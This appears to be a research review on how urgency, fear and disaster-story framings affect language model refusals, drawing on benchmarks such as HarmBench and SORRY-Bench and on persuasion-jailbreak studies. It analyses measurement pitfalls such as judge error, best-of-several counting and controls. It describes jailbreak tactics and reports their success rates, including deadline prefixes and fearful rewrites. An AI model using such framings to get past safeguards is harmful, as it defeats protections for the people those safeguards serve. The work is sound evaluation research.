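# Measured effects of emergency and urgency framing on language model refusals

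## Emergency framings and how their effect is measured

A large language model refuses when it declines to provide what a user asked for, usually with an apology and a short explanation. A model trained only to predict text will continue a set of dangerous instructions as readily as a recipe, so developers train it further, on instructions and on human preferences between answers, to turn some requests down. The aim is to make misuse harder. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, pointed to early signs that models could write malware, help trick people into giving up access or secrets, and even help design chemical and biological weapons. Each developer decides which requests its models should refuse, and what they refuse changes between versions. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, put the same 440 unsafe requests to 56 models and found that Meta's 70-billion-parameter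 Llama 2 complied with 12% of them, while its successor Llama 3 complied with 35%.

People who want a restricted answer often add that they are in a hurry, that they are frightened, or that somebody is dying. A framing is added text of this kind that changes neither the information requested nor how dangerous it is. In an urgency framing, the user asks for an answer immediately or before a deadline. In an emergency framing, the user says that someone's life or safety is in danger, with or without a deadline.

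### Four ingredients

Studies often mix four elements that are better kept separate. A request for how to mend a punctured bicycle tyre, which no model would refuse, can serve as an example.

- **A deadline:** the race starts in twenty minutes.
- **Expressed fear or desperation:** the writer is close to tears and has nobody else to ask.
- **A surrounding disaster:** the question follows a paragraph about a storm that has flooded the valley, and need not refer to the storm at all.
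- **A claim that the answer saves lives:** the rider is carrying insulin to a neighbour who will die without it.

Only the last of these is an argument for answering, because it makes refusal look worse than compliance. A deadline explains why an answer should come quickly, but not whether the model should give one. There is no particular reason to expect the four effects to have the same size or direction.

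Some classifications partly separate the elements of an emergency framing. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), which builds on a catalogue of forty persuasion techniques by Zeng and colleagues, lists urgency and scarcity separately from appeals to emotion. Experiments usually separate these elements less clearly. For example, a first-person story about a hurricane contains both a disaster and a frightened narrator, so a result for the story cannot be divided between them.

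### The standard experiment

Researchers start with a set of requests that the model ought to refuse and make a second version of each with the framing added. They send both versions to the model under the same settings and collect the responses. A judge model, which is another language model or a trained classifier, labels each response as refusal or compliance, because there are usually too many for people to read. The share labelled as compliance is the compliance rate. Security researchers call it the attack success rate (ASR), which Mazeika and colleagues write as

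ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's response, y is the harmful behaviour the prompt aims at, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The effect of the framing is the difference between the rate with it and the rate without it.

Three request sets recur in this literature:

- **AdvBench** (Zou and colleagues, 2023) holds 520 short harmful instructions, all of them phrased as commands.
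- **HarmBench** holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, in seven areas that include cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons.
- **SORRY-Bench** holds 440 requests, ten in each of 44 topics, from fraud and self-harm to unqualified legal advice.

The choice of test requests affects what a rise in compliance means. The HarmBench team removed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, so a model that answers one of the remaining requests has fairly clearly failed. Other sets are less strictly filtered. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the "harmful" requests behind an earlier large comparison and found that only one of ten filed under prohibited political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. If a framing gets a model to answer the other nine more often, the model is hardly less safe.

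What a comparison measures also depends on how the framing is added to the prompt. Putting a sentence or a story before the request leaves the wording of the request unchanged. Having another model rewrite the whole message in a desperate tone produces a more natural prompt, but the rewrite may also soften or blur the request, in which case the comparison no longer isolates the effect of tone.

Chance also affects the results. Models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so a model can refuse a prompt on the first try and answer it on the second. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 unframed requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), twenty times each across four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests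 changed label at least once among refusal, partial answer and compliance. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% changed, some of them only because the judge's labels were inconsistent. A study that sends each version of a request once will therefore find some requests that "flip" under urgency framing but would have flipped without it. These flips largely cancel out over hundreds of requests, but not in a handful of examples.

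### Why the control must match in length

An emergency framing adds emotional content, but it also makes the prompt longer and surrounds the request with unrelated text, and either of these could change how often a model refuses. A framed request is therefore better compared with a neutral control, which adds unemotional text of about the same length, than with the bare request.

*FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of stressful stories and neutral passages, both about 200 tokens long, on compliance with AdvBench requests. The stories described events such as an ambush, a hurricane and a motorway crash, while the neutral passages covered two-chamber legislatures and vacuum-cleaner instructions. Each text was placed in the system prompt, which sets up a model before the user's message arrives. Pooled over ten models, compliance was 2.61% after the stressful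 stories, 1.58% after the neutral passages and 1.81% with no added text. Stress therefore raised compliance by 65% in relative terms against the neutral passages, but by 44% against the request alone. The difference between the two baselines could be due to chance, yet it changes the reported increase by 21 percentage points. Text length did not predict compliance in their data. The design's weakness is that it has only two neutral passages, so any peculiarity of either one affects every comparison with them.

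### Points, percentages and odds

The same experiment can show a rise of 65% and a rise of one percentage point, as it does here. To take simpler numbers, suppose compliance is 2% without the emergency framing and 3% with it. The difference is 1 percentage point, and the relative increase is 50%, because 1 is half of 2. The odds ratio compares the number of complying responses per refusal, which is 3/97 (0.0309) with the framing and 2/98 (0.0204) without it. The odds ratio is therefore about 1.52, where 1 would mean no effect.

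| Compliance without and with framing | Percentage points | Relative change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | +1 | +50% | 1.52 |
| 40% to 60% | +20 | +50% | 2.25 |
| 1.58% to 2.61% (Kuznetsov and colleagues) | +1.03 | +65% | 1.67 |

The first two rows show the same relative change, but the first represents one extra answer per hundred requests and the second represents twenty. Relative changes look dramatic when the baseline is close to zero, as it usually is for well-trained models. Odds ratios allow comparison between models with very different starting points, because a model that already complies 60% of the time cannot triple its rate but can triple its odds. At low rates, the odds ratio is close to the simple ratio of the two rates, and readers can easily mistake it for a large effect if the rates themselves are missing.

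Detecting a change in a low rate also requires many responses. In a test with 100 requests, 2% and 3% differ by a single answer. Kuznetsov and colleagues had 26,000 responses after stressful stories and 10,400 after neutral ones, but only five of their ten models showed a significant rise when analyzed individually.

### The best of several wordings

A much larger distortion can come from how a study counts successes. Suppose a researcher tries eleven wordings of each request, and each wording succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others. All eleven fail with probability 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57, so at least one succeeds 43% of the time. If the study compares that with a single unframed try, which also succeeds 5% of the time, framing will seem to have multiplied compliance by more than eight, although no wording raised the success rate. For K independent tries that each succeed with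 probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The inflation in real data is usually smaller than this formula gives, because a request that fails in one wording tends to fail in the next.

Sampling a model repeatedly can greatly raise the measured success rate, even without any added framing. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each at a high temperature, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for single tries on the same model, though it used a somewhat different judge.

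*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) tested eleven emotional and social tones, including fear and desperation, on sixteen models. Average compliance with HarmBench requests was about 10% with the original wording and 36% with the rewritten versions, but no single tone exceeded 13.8% in the paper's breakdown by tone. The most likely explanation is that the 36% figure counts a request as answered if any of its eleven rewrites succeeded. If so, the most effective tone adds about 3 points rather than 26. The breakdown may also pool the rewrites with cruder fixed templates, which would lower the figures for each tone.

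The 43% counts the best of eleven wordings, so it describes fairly well the chances of a determined person who tries them all, but it doesn't measure the effect of a fearful tone. To measure that, a study has to report each wording separately or give the unframed request the same number of tries.

### How judges err

All of these figures depend on the judge's labels, and judges define compliance differently. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt as a success even if the resulting instructions would not work, because they want to measure willingness separately from skill. Xie and colleagues count any response with substantial content that helps the unsafe purpose as compliance, even if it opens with an apology, and count an eager opening with nothing useful after it as a refusal. Larsen puts partial answers in a separate category. Compliance rates from different studies are therefore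 not directly comparable.

Given a definition, a judge can still label a harmless response as compliance (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Xie and colleagues compared judges with about 7,000 human labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.79, a small model they had trained for the job 0.81, the HarmBench classifier 0.53, and a simple search for refusal phrases 0.37. They also noticed that after persuasive rewording, some models produced bullet lists that looked like compliance but did nothing to fulfil the request, a problem that bears directly on emotional framings.

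*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a far harsher audit, based on 6,642 human labels of responses to HarmBench requests. The responses came from four open-weight models, some asked directly and others under automated attacks. An initial judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but the human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four established judges did little better than chance. This test is harder than ordinary use because the initial judge had filtered out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The attacks also didn't include emergency framings. Still, a compliance rate is the share of responses that a judge flags, and when the true rate is 2%, a few wrongly flagged refusals can outnumber the responses that actually complied.

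If a judge made the same errors on framed and unframed responses, the comparison would survive in blurred form. The trouble starts when the errors differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for single tries:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. In the paper's example, two systems both comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other.

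At the low rates of harmful responses typical of emergency framings, a small difference in the judge's errors can look like an effect of the framing. Suppose the true rate is 2% with and without the framing, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses in both cases. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses to plain requests and 2% of harmless responses to framed ones, the measured rates are 2.8% and 3.8%. That one-point rise is about as large as the effect in *FreakOut-LLM*, yet the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Such a difference in errors is plausible because a refusal to a frightened user may well be longer and include sympathy and safety advice that a judge could mistake for help. Kuznetsov and colleagues hid the stories from their judge, which prevents the framing from directly affecting the label but doesn't help if the refusals themselves read differently. Checking for that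 requires human labels on both framed and unframed responses.

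## Short statements of time pressure

A deadline is not a reason to answer a request, so if mentioning one changes compliance, the change must come from the tone, what the words suggest about the user, or the extra text in the prompt.

### Nine sentences in front of the same requests

The most direct test is an informal experiment published on an internet forum without peer review. The experimenter added a fixed prefix of one or two sentences to each of the 440 SORRY-Bench requests, leaving the requests unchanged. The urgency prefix described the matter as time-critical and told the model to answer immediately and prioritize speed. A scarcity prefix presented the exchange as the user's only chance. The other seven prefixes relied mainly on other tactics, such as flattery or guilt, although the threat prefix also demanded immediate action. A baseline condition had no prefix.

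The experiment tested a small and a large open-weight model from each of three families: OpenAI's gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). It ran every combination 16 times at a temperature of 0.7, producing about 422,000 responses. The larger gpt-oss model classified each response as a refusal or compliance. The table shows the median change in compliance from the baseline.

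| Prefix | gpt-oss | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | −34.2% | −18.6% | −2.5% |
| Scarcity ("only shot") | −32.0% | −3.7% | +0.7% |
| Threat to end the session | −34.0% | −13.1% | −36.3% |
| Guilt | −40.7% | −15.2% | −13.7% |
| Flattery | −33.4% | −13.9% | −14.9% |
| Promise of a favour in return | −34.0% | +5.6% | −8.6% |
| Memory of a grandmother | −34.0% | −34.4% | −25.1% |
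| "Take a deep breath" | −27.6% | +5.7% | −9.2% |
| Answer as an expert | −30.0% | +18.5% | +40.5% |

Urgency lowered compliance in all three families, though the change in Qwen was close to zero. The scarcity prefix had a clear effect only in gpt-oss. Asking for an expert's answer was the only addition that reliably raised compliance. Its average effect across all six models was statistically significant (p = 0.0024), although it lowered compliance in gpt-oss.

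The published tables contain only relative changes, so a 34% fall could mean 3 percentage points or 14, depending on the baseline. The margin of error is also uncertain, because the experimenter puts the relative standard error on SORRY-Bench at about 18% but doesn't make clear whether that applies to a single run or to the average of sixteen. If it applies to a single run, averaging would cut it to between 4% and 5%, and the fall in Llama would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If it applies to the average, that fall is about one standard error and could easily be noise.

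### The drop in gpt-oss is not about time

Most of the drop in gpt-oss's compliance under urgency (first row) has some cause other than time pressure. All nine prefixes lowered the model's compliance, by 33.3% on average, and the urgency prefix lowered it by almost exactly that much. Even telling the model to take a deep breath and slow down, which is close to the opposite of urgency, lowered compliance by 27.6%.

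One possible explanation is the baseline. All nine figures for a family use the same unframed runs as their denominator, so anything unusual in those runs would shift every figure in the same direction. Another is that gpt-oss may refuse more readily whenever a stock phrase precedes a harmful request, perhaps because so many known attacks begin that way. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

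The experiment didn't include a neutral prefix of similar length, which would have been a better control. The deep-breath prefix is a poor substitute because it also tells the model how to behave, but using it as the control changes the results for all three models. Urgency then lowers compliance by about 9% in gpt-oss (0.658/0.724 ≈ 0.91) instead of 34%, and by about 23% in Llama instead of 19%. In Qwen, it raises compliance by about 7% instead of lowering it by 2.5%. These figures are rough because they divide one median by another, but they leave the direction of the effect in Qwen uncertain.

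The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the six models under test, so it was not an independent judge of its own responses. Training that leads a model to write cautious half-answers may also lead it to label such answers as refusals. This problem mainly affects comparisons between model families. It would affect comparisons between prefixes only if a prefix changed the style of the responses. The urgency prefix may well do that, because it instructs the model to put speed first, and a hurried answer may contain too little substance to count as compliance.

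The urgency prefix also combines a claim about time with an instruction to hurry, though a user with a deadline may still want a careful answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that no model has reason to refuse, the same prefix lowered scores by 6.8%, the largest drop of the nine. The drop is within the margin of error, but it is consistent with the instruction making answers worse in general.

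### Time pressure as a persuasion technique

By January 2024, researchers were treating deadlines as a possible way around refusals. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) groups forty persuasion techniques from psychology, communication research and marketing into thirteen strategies. It places time pressure under scarcity, alongside limited supply, and traces both to research on advertising, where the typical example is a shop's offer that ends tonight. Appeals to negative emotion and threats belong to other strategies, so a user who expresses fear and cites a deadline would be using at least two techniques.

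To compare the 40 techniques, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 42 harmful requests, three for each of 14 risk areas based on OpenAI's usage policies. They then trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request using a named technique. They used 120 training examples, three per technique, all based on one request about an incendiary weapon. The trained model wrote 20 versions of each request for each technique, and the researchers sent the resulting 33,600 prompts to an ordinary GPT-3.5. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

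GPT-3.5 refused all 42 requests in their plain form. Logical appeal and endorsement by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some risk areas, while threats were generally less effective. The paper's discussion doesn't describe time pressure as especially strong or weak. It notes that the same technique can work well on one topic and poorly on another. Logical appeal, for example, worked very well on requests for unauthorised legal practice and less well on political campaigning.

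The scan counts every rewrite separately, so a technique's score is an average over 840 prompts and doesn't benefit from picking the best wording. The paper's best-known result, a success rate of at least 92% on three models, comes from a different test. For each of fifty requests, the researchers went through all forty techniques up to ten times and stopped at the first success. A request could therefore get as many as 400 tries, so the figure can't be attributed to time pressure or any other single technique.

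In a later study of human attackers, Giarrusso and colleagues included urgency and scarcity persuasion as a category but did not isolate its effect. They define it as simulated urgency or limited resources that put artificial pressure on the model. They had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, in 1,364 conversations. Attempts that used any kind of persuasion succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for attempts with no technique. But the persuasion figure covers six groups of techniques, from logic to coercion, and most conversations combined several techniques. The students also chose their own methods, so the more skilled among them may have favoured persuasion.

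### A limit of sixty seconds

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, found a much larger effect of time pressure in the opposite direction. It tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. The study used two requests that the model often refused, one to insult the user and one to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and condition, or 28,000 in total.

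The researchers tested scarcity with a time limit. The user first asked for help with an unspecified task and said that the model had only 60 seconds to help. In the control, the user said that there was "an infinite amount of time". Both versions continued with the same stored reply, in which the model agreed to do its best, and the user then made the actual request. The researchers also tested the request with no preamble, as the control for another principle, commitment.

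| Request to GPT-4o mini | Bare request | Unlimited time | Sixty seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult the user | 18.8% | 13.2% | 85.1% |
| Explain lidocaine synthesis | 0.7% | 47.9% | 77.0% |

The deadline raised compliance by 72 percentage points for the insult and 29 points for the drug compared with the unlimited-time control (odds ratios of about 38 and 3.6). With 1,000 conversations per cell, these differences are too large to be due to chance.

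In the lidocaine row, compliance rose from under 1% to 48% with only a preamble in which the user offered unlimited time. The deadline added another 29 points, so more than half of the total rise came without any urgency. The stored reply is a plausible cause, because the model has apparently already agreed to help by the time the real request arrives. Compliance reached 100% in the commitment condition, where the model had first answered a milder request. The stored reply can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same preamble slightly lowered compliance with the insult.

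The control is also not neutral about time, because it offers unlimited time. The comparison is therefore between a short limit and an explicit absence of limits, neither of which an ordinary user would mention. A control that mentioned something unrelated to time, followed by the same stored reply, would come closer to isolating the effect of the deadline.

A more general problem is that small changes of wording had very large effects on this model. The seven control prompts for lidocaine, none of which was meant to persuade, produced compliance rates from 0.7% to 99.9%. The highest rate came from a control that opened with a compliment to the human species. The result for a single wording of a deadline is therefore weak evidence about deadlines in general. Repeating that wording 1,000 times measures its effect precisely but doesn't show whether other wordings would have the same effect.

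Meincke and colleagues partly tested this by adding three insults and two drugs, for a total of 70,000 conversations. The average effect of all seven principles fell from 39 points to 28. Commitment remained the most reliable, but the order of the others changed between analyses. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle were uninformative because the model either always complied with the control or never complied at all. In the rest, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. On the study's web page, they add that other ways of expressing scarcity gave varied results.

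The model under test, GPT-4o mini, was again the judge. It saw only the response, so the deadline couldn't directly influence its labels, and it is easy to decide whether a reply contains an insult. However, the requests are mild. An insult that the user has asked for harms nobody, and instructions for making a dental anaesthetic are much less dangerous than instructions for making a chemical weapon. The results establish that a deadline can change whether this model refuses a borderline request, but they don't show how it affects requests the model firmly refuses.

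### A countdown on newer models

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their earlier work on newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched on. They replaced the insult with requests to synthesise six regulated substances, each from a different pharmacological category, including a steroid, a stimulant and a barbiturate. The substances came from official US lists, after a pilot excluded those the models always or never helped with. The researchers ran 126,000 conversations, 500 for each combination of model, substance, principle and condition.

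Scarcity raised compliance by 9 percentage points, from 54% to 63%, with an odds ratio of about 1.45. This effect was smaller than average: across all seven principles, compliance rose by 16 points, from 35.3% to 51.3%. A judge model rated each response as no, partial or full compliance, where partial meant, for instance, naming the chemicals but withholding the quantities. Its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

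This replicates the general idea with a different manipulation. Both versions of the scarcity prompt present the request as a machine-readable message to a piece of software. The treatment adds a notice that the system is about to restart, with a countdown of a little over 80 seconds, but nobody says they are in a hurry. The control omits the notice, so the two versions differ in length and content as well as time pressure. The format may also matter more than the countdown. The scarcity control already had a compliance rate of 54%, while four of the other six controls, which were written as ordinary questions or scenes, had rates between 19% and 25%.

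*How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, an article in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, takes the weaker effects as a sign that newer models are harder to persuade. That may be true, but the two scarcity results don't show it, because the models, requests, wording and starting rates all differed between the studies. Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller average partly to the easier request in the first study, and warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles.

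### Why a prefix and a rewrite can disagree

In the forum experiment, a statement of urgency lowered compliance or left it unchanged. But in studies where another model rewrites the whole request, scarcity can be one of the strongest techniques. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, had a model without safety training rewrite all 520 AdvBench requests seven times, once for each of Cialdini's principles. They scored the responses of six open-weight models from 0 to 1 for the amount of harmful information. Scarcity had the highest average score across the models. It ranked first for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, third for Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, and sixth of seven for Phi-4.

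Much of the disagreement probably arises because a rewriting model can replace the harmful command with something milder, while a prefix leaves it unchanged. Any training that taught the target model to refuse the command therefore still applies when a prefix is added. When Zeng and colleagues first tried using GPT-4 to rewrite requests, it turned a question about self-harm into a request for healthy ways of coping. They trained their own rewriting model to avoid such failures, and found that 92.9% of its rewrites applied the intended technique. But a rewrite can apply the technique correctly and still be a milder request than the original. One of their printed examples, an appeal to negative emotion, is a request for only a high-level description of the chemistry behind a weapon.

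Rewriting also tends to add reasons. A one-line prefix can leave a deadline unexplained, but a fluent message about a deadline usually has to include the reason for it. In Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam's example of the shared identity principle, a command to build a tool against government censorship becomes an invitation to join a struggle for online freedom and privacy. The new version contains both an appeal to solidarity and a good cause, and either could change the response. Their definition of scarcity, that people value whatever is scarce, doesn't require a deadline, so a high score for scarcity may have little to do with time pressure.

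Each study's baseline compliance rate limits the effects it can detect. GPT-3.5 refused every plain request in the scan by Zeng and colleagues, so no technique could have lowered compliance there. SORRY-Bench includes many requests that models answer without any framing, so compliance can fall. If time pressure made some models more cautious and others less, a study with a baseline of zero would record only the increases in compliance.

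Differences in counting widen the gap further. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam report that persuasive rewriting raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 20.0% to 45.8%, but the second figure counts a request as answered if any of its seven rewrites succeeded. Sending the original request seven times might have done as well. If each try had an independent 20% chance, at least one would succeed 79% of the time, though the real figure would be lower. The ranking of the persuasion principles avoids this problem by averaging the score of one rewrite per request. It shows which principle did best, but not how much scarcity improved on a neutral rewrite.

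The sixty-second study needs a separate explanation, because its deadline was as short and plain as any prefix and its requests kept their original wording. The deadline came in an earlier message, followed by a stored promise to help, and then the request came in a message of its own. The deadline also limited the time available for helping and didn't tell the model to rush. Any of these differences could matter, and so could the model, because the study used GPT-4o mini, which was not among the six in the forum experiment.

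Two simple comparisons would show more about whether a deadline itself affects refusals than another ranking of techniques would. For rewrites, the same model could rephrase each request once with a deadline and once in a neutral tone, and human readers could check that both versions still ask for the same thing. For prefixes, several wordings of the deadline could be compared with several neutral sentences of equal length, on the same models. If the deadline has an effect of its own, it should appear in both tests.

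## Fearful wording and disaster stories around a request

A frightened user may not mention time. Researchers have added fear to restricted requests in two main ways, neither of which gives the model a reason to answer. They either reword the request so that its writer sounds scared or desperate, or leave it unchanged and put an alarming story elsewhere in the prompt.

### Eleven tones of voice

Panda and Rai compared eleven tones. They define the fearful tone as expressing worry, panic or fear, and the desperate tone as covering "begging or urgent requests for help". The other nine range from politeness and curiosity to open threats. Panda and Rai sampled 200 requests from HarmBench, 156 from MultiJail, which comes from research on refusals in different languages, and 156 from JailbreakHub, which comes from a study of prompts that people had circulated for getting around refusals.

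Each request appeared in every tone in two forms. The first was a template, a fixed, handwritten wrapper that contained the harmful request word for word. The second was a contextualised rewrite, in which GPT-4.1 rephrased the whole request in the chosen tone, following instructions to keep its meaning. Sixteen models answered at temperature zero, and GPT-4.1 labelled each response as ethical or unethical.

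In the fearful template, the user is nervous about asking and hopes not to be judged, and in the desperate one, the user has nobody else to turn to. Neither template mentions a danger or a deadline, so the experiment tests expressed emotion almost in isolation.

### Fear and desperation give different results

The table shows average compliance across the sixteen models. The rates for the original requests and for the two sets of eleven versions are unweighted means of the paper's figures for each model.

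| Wording | HarmBench | MultiJail | JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 10.4% | 4.9% | 32.1% |
| Fearful | 13.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Desperate | 4.7% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Average of the eleven tones | 7.4% | 4.7% | 11.3% |
| Eleven templates, counted together | 19.8% | 19.8% | 45.4% |
| Eleven rewrites, counted together | 36.1% | 28.8% | 48.7% |

Fearful wording got slightly more answers than the original wording on HarmBench and MultiJail, while desperate wording got fewer on all three collections. On HarmBench, the odds ratio for getting an answer was about 1.3 for fearful wording and 0.4 for desperate wording.

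The averages also combine gains and losses. Panda and Rai report how many of the harmful answers in each tone came from requests that the same model had refused in their original form. For fearful wording on HarmBench, these new answers make up 9.7 of the 13.2 points. The other 3.5 points come from requests that models had also answered in the original wording. The original rate was 10.4 points, so models no longer answered about 7 points of those requests when the wording was fearful. Counting only the new answers would overstate the net gain of about 3 points more than threefold.

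The results by tone combine templates and rewrites, which could hide a larger effect. If the 13.2% averages equal numbers of each and the template contributed nothing, fearful rewrites alone could have reached as much as 26%. The paper doesn't give the figures needed for a closer estimate.

The JailbreakHub results are harder to interpret. Compliance was between 9.7% and 12.8% for every tone, about a third of the rate for the original requests. It is hard to believe that politeness, flattery and hostility all cut compliance by roughly two thirds. Rewriting may remove something other than tone, which would explain part of the drop. When GPT-4.1 turned the styled prompts back into neutral ones, as a test of a defence, average compliance on JailbreakHub was 5.7%, far below the original 32.1%. On HarmBench it was 11.0%, close to the original. But the templates keep the original text intact, so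 the figures by tone and by model may also use different denominators. If they do, the small gain for fear on HarmBench is uncertain too.

### Where the 57 points come from

Panda and Rai's headline result, a rise in compliance of up to 57 percentage points, comes from a single model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It complied with 7.0% of HarmBench requests in their original wording and 64.5% when they were rewritten. This is the largest rise in 96 comparisons (sixteen models, three collections and two methods). On average, rewrites raised compliance by 26 points on HarmBench, 24 on MultiJail and 17 on JailbreakHub.

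All of these gains appear to be measured by comparing eleven attempts with one. The paper never defines how the comparison by model counts a success, but its figures strongly suggest that each request received a single mark, however many versions of it the model saw. With 200 HarmBench requests, each request accounts for half a percentage point, and all 32 styled HarmBench figures are multiples of 0.5. An average over 2,200 responses (200 requests in eleven tones) would be a multiple of 0.5 only about one time in five.

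Most likely, a request counted as answered if any of its eleven versions succeeded. This fits Panda and Rai's description of the increase as evidence that "at least one linguistic style" gets past safeguards. If they had instead picked one tone per request, the HarmBench figure should have been near 7.4%, the average for a single tone, but it was 36.1%. The combined figure is also plausible if the tones often succeeded on the same requests, since eleven independent tones with the reported success rates would have produced at least one success on more than half of the requests.

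The neutral rewrites could show how much of the gain comes from tone, but Panda and Rai don't specify whether each HarmBench request had one neutral version or eleven. If each had eleven and also counted as answered when any of them succeeded, the 11.0% would show that extra attempts add little by themselves, and tone would account for most of the 36.1%. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because eleven neutral versions of a request are probably more alike than eleven emotional ones. If each had only one, the 11.0% is the result of another single attempt.

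### What else changes when a model rewrites a request

The fearful rewrites may succeed partly because of their grammar. In the example that Panda and Rai print, the user asks how they could do harm. The fearful version changes this to a worried question about what someone else might do, while the desperate version keeps the user's question and adds a plea. Curiosity, the most successful tone on HarmBench at 13.8%, also leaves the user out of the question in this example. One example can't establish a general pattern, but if the pattern holds, the difference between fear and desperation may depend more on who would carry out the harmful act than on how upset the writer sounds.

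A neutral rewrite with the same grammar would test this. *Mood Matters* (2026) made similar rewrites, using a Llama model to put each of 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless lookalikes into seven other syntactic forms. These varied in mood (for example, a question instead of a command), tense and voice, but were meant to keep the same meaning. The study was partly motivated by an earlier finding that refusal training carries over poorly to requests in the past tense.

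A speaker can sound frightened without changing a word, so speech allows emotion to be tested separately from wording in a way that text does not. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) used synthesised spoken versions of harmful instructions in several emotions and intensities, keeping the words and the speaker's identity fixed. Some emotions and intensities drew more unsafe responses than others. Emotion can therefore affect refusals without any rewording, at least in models that process sound.

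Panda and Rai's labels raise a further doubt because their judge marked a response as unethical if it contained harmful, offensive, biased or otherwise unethical content, whether or not it fulfilled the request. One of their published successes answers a question about spreading a virus on an underground railway by saying that infections pass through touch, coughs and contaminated surfaces, which is common knowledge.

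Two human raters labeled 400 responses to check the judge, GPT-4.1. It agreed with them on 92.5%, missed an unethical response in 6% of cases and wrongly flagged a harmless one in 1.5%. But all 400 responses were to the original HarmBench requests, so the check can't show whether the judge made different errors on responses to fearful users. The judge's instructions included the question as well as the answer, so the question's tone may have influenced the label.

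### Disaster stories that have nothing to do with the request

In their FreakOut-LLM experiment, Kuznetsov and colleagues avoided the rewriting problem by leaving all 520 AdvBench requests unchanged. They put the frightening text in the system prompt, using first-person stories that Ben-Zion and colleagues had adapted from clinical training materials. Each narrator describes bodily sensations during a combat ambush, a hurricane, a home invasion, a motorway collision or a desert patrol. The user's message is a harmful request unrelated to the story.

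The experiment also included six relaxing texts, such as an autumn walk and a tropical beach, to separate the effect of stress from that of emotional or vivid writing in general. Pooled over the ten models, compliance after the relaxing texts was 1.61%, practically the same as after neutral ones (p = 0.84), so calm scenes didn't make the models any safer and immersive writing alone didn't raise compliance. After the stressful stories, the pooled rate was 2.61%. The odds ratio for stressful against neutral text was 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 1.99).

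The researchers matched the neutral texts to the stories in length and also tested the effect of length directly, using longer versions of some stories. They ran a logistic regression on the 59,800 responses from the five open-weight models to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of compliance with the others held constant. Using the longer version multiplied the odds by 0.98 (p = 0.61), whereas stress multiplied them by 1.65 compared with neutral text. No neutral text had a longer version, so the long stories lack a length-matched control. However, the longer versions of the stressful stories produced slightly less compliance on average than the short ones, which is evidence against length as the cause.

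Results for the individual stories are available for the same five models.

| Text in the system prompt | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Combat ambush | 4.19% | 4.54% |
| Home invasion | 4.12% | 3.42% |
| Hurricane | 3.77% | 3.23% |
| Motorway collision | 3.69% | 3.73% |
| Desert patrol | 3.23% | 2.85% |
| Relaxing texts (lowest to highest) | 1.96% to 2.73% | 2.15% to 3.04% |
| Neutral texts | 2.35% and 2.54% | none |

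### How much weight thirteen texts can bear

The relaxing texts can serve as extra controls, which largely makes up for having only two neutral ones. Among the short versions, each of the five stressful stories produced more compliance than any of the other eight texts. If stress made no difference, the chance of the stressful stories taking the top five places would be 1 in 1,287. This calculation treats each story as a single observation, so it doesn't depend on the thousands of responses being independent.

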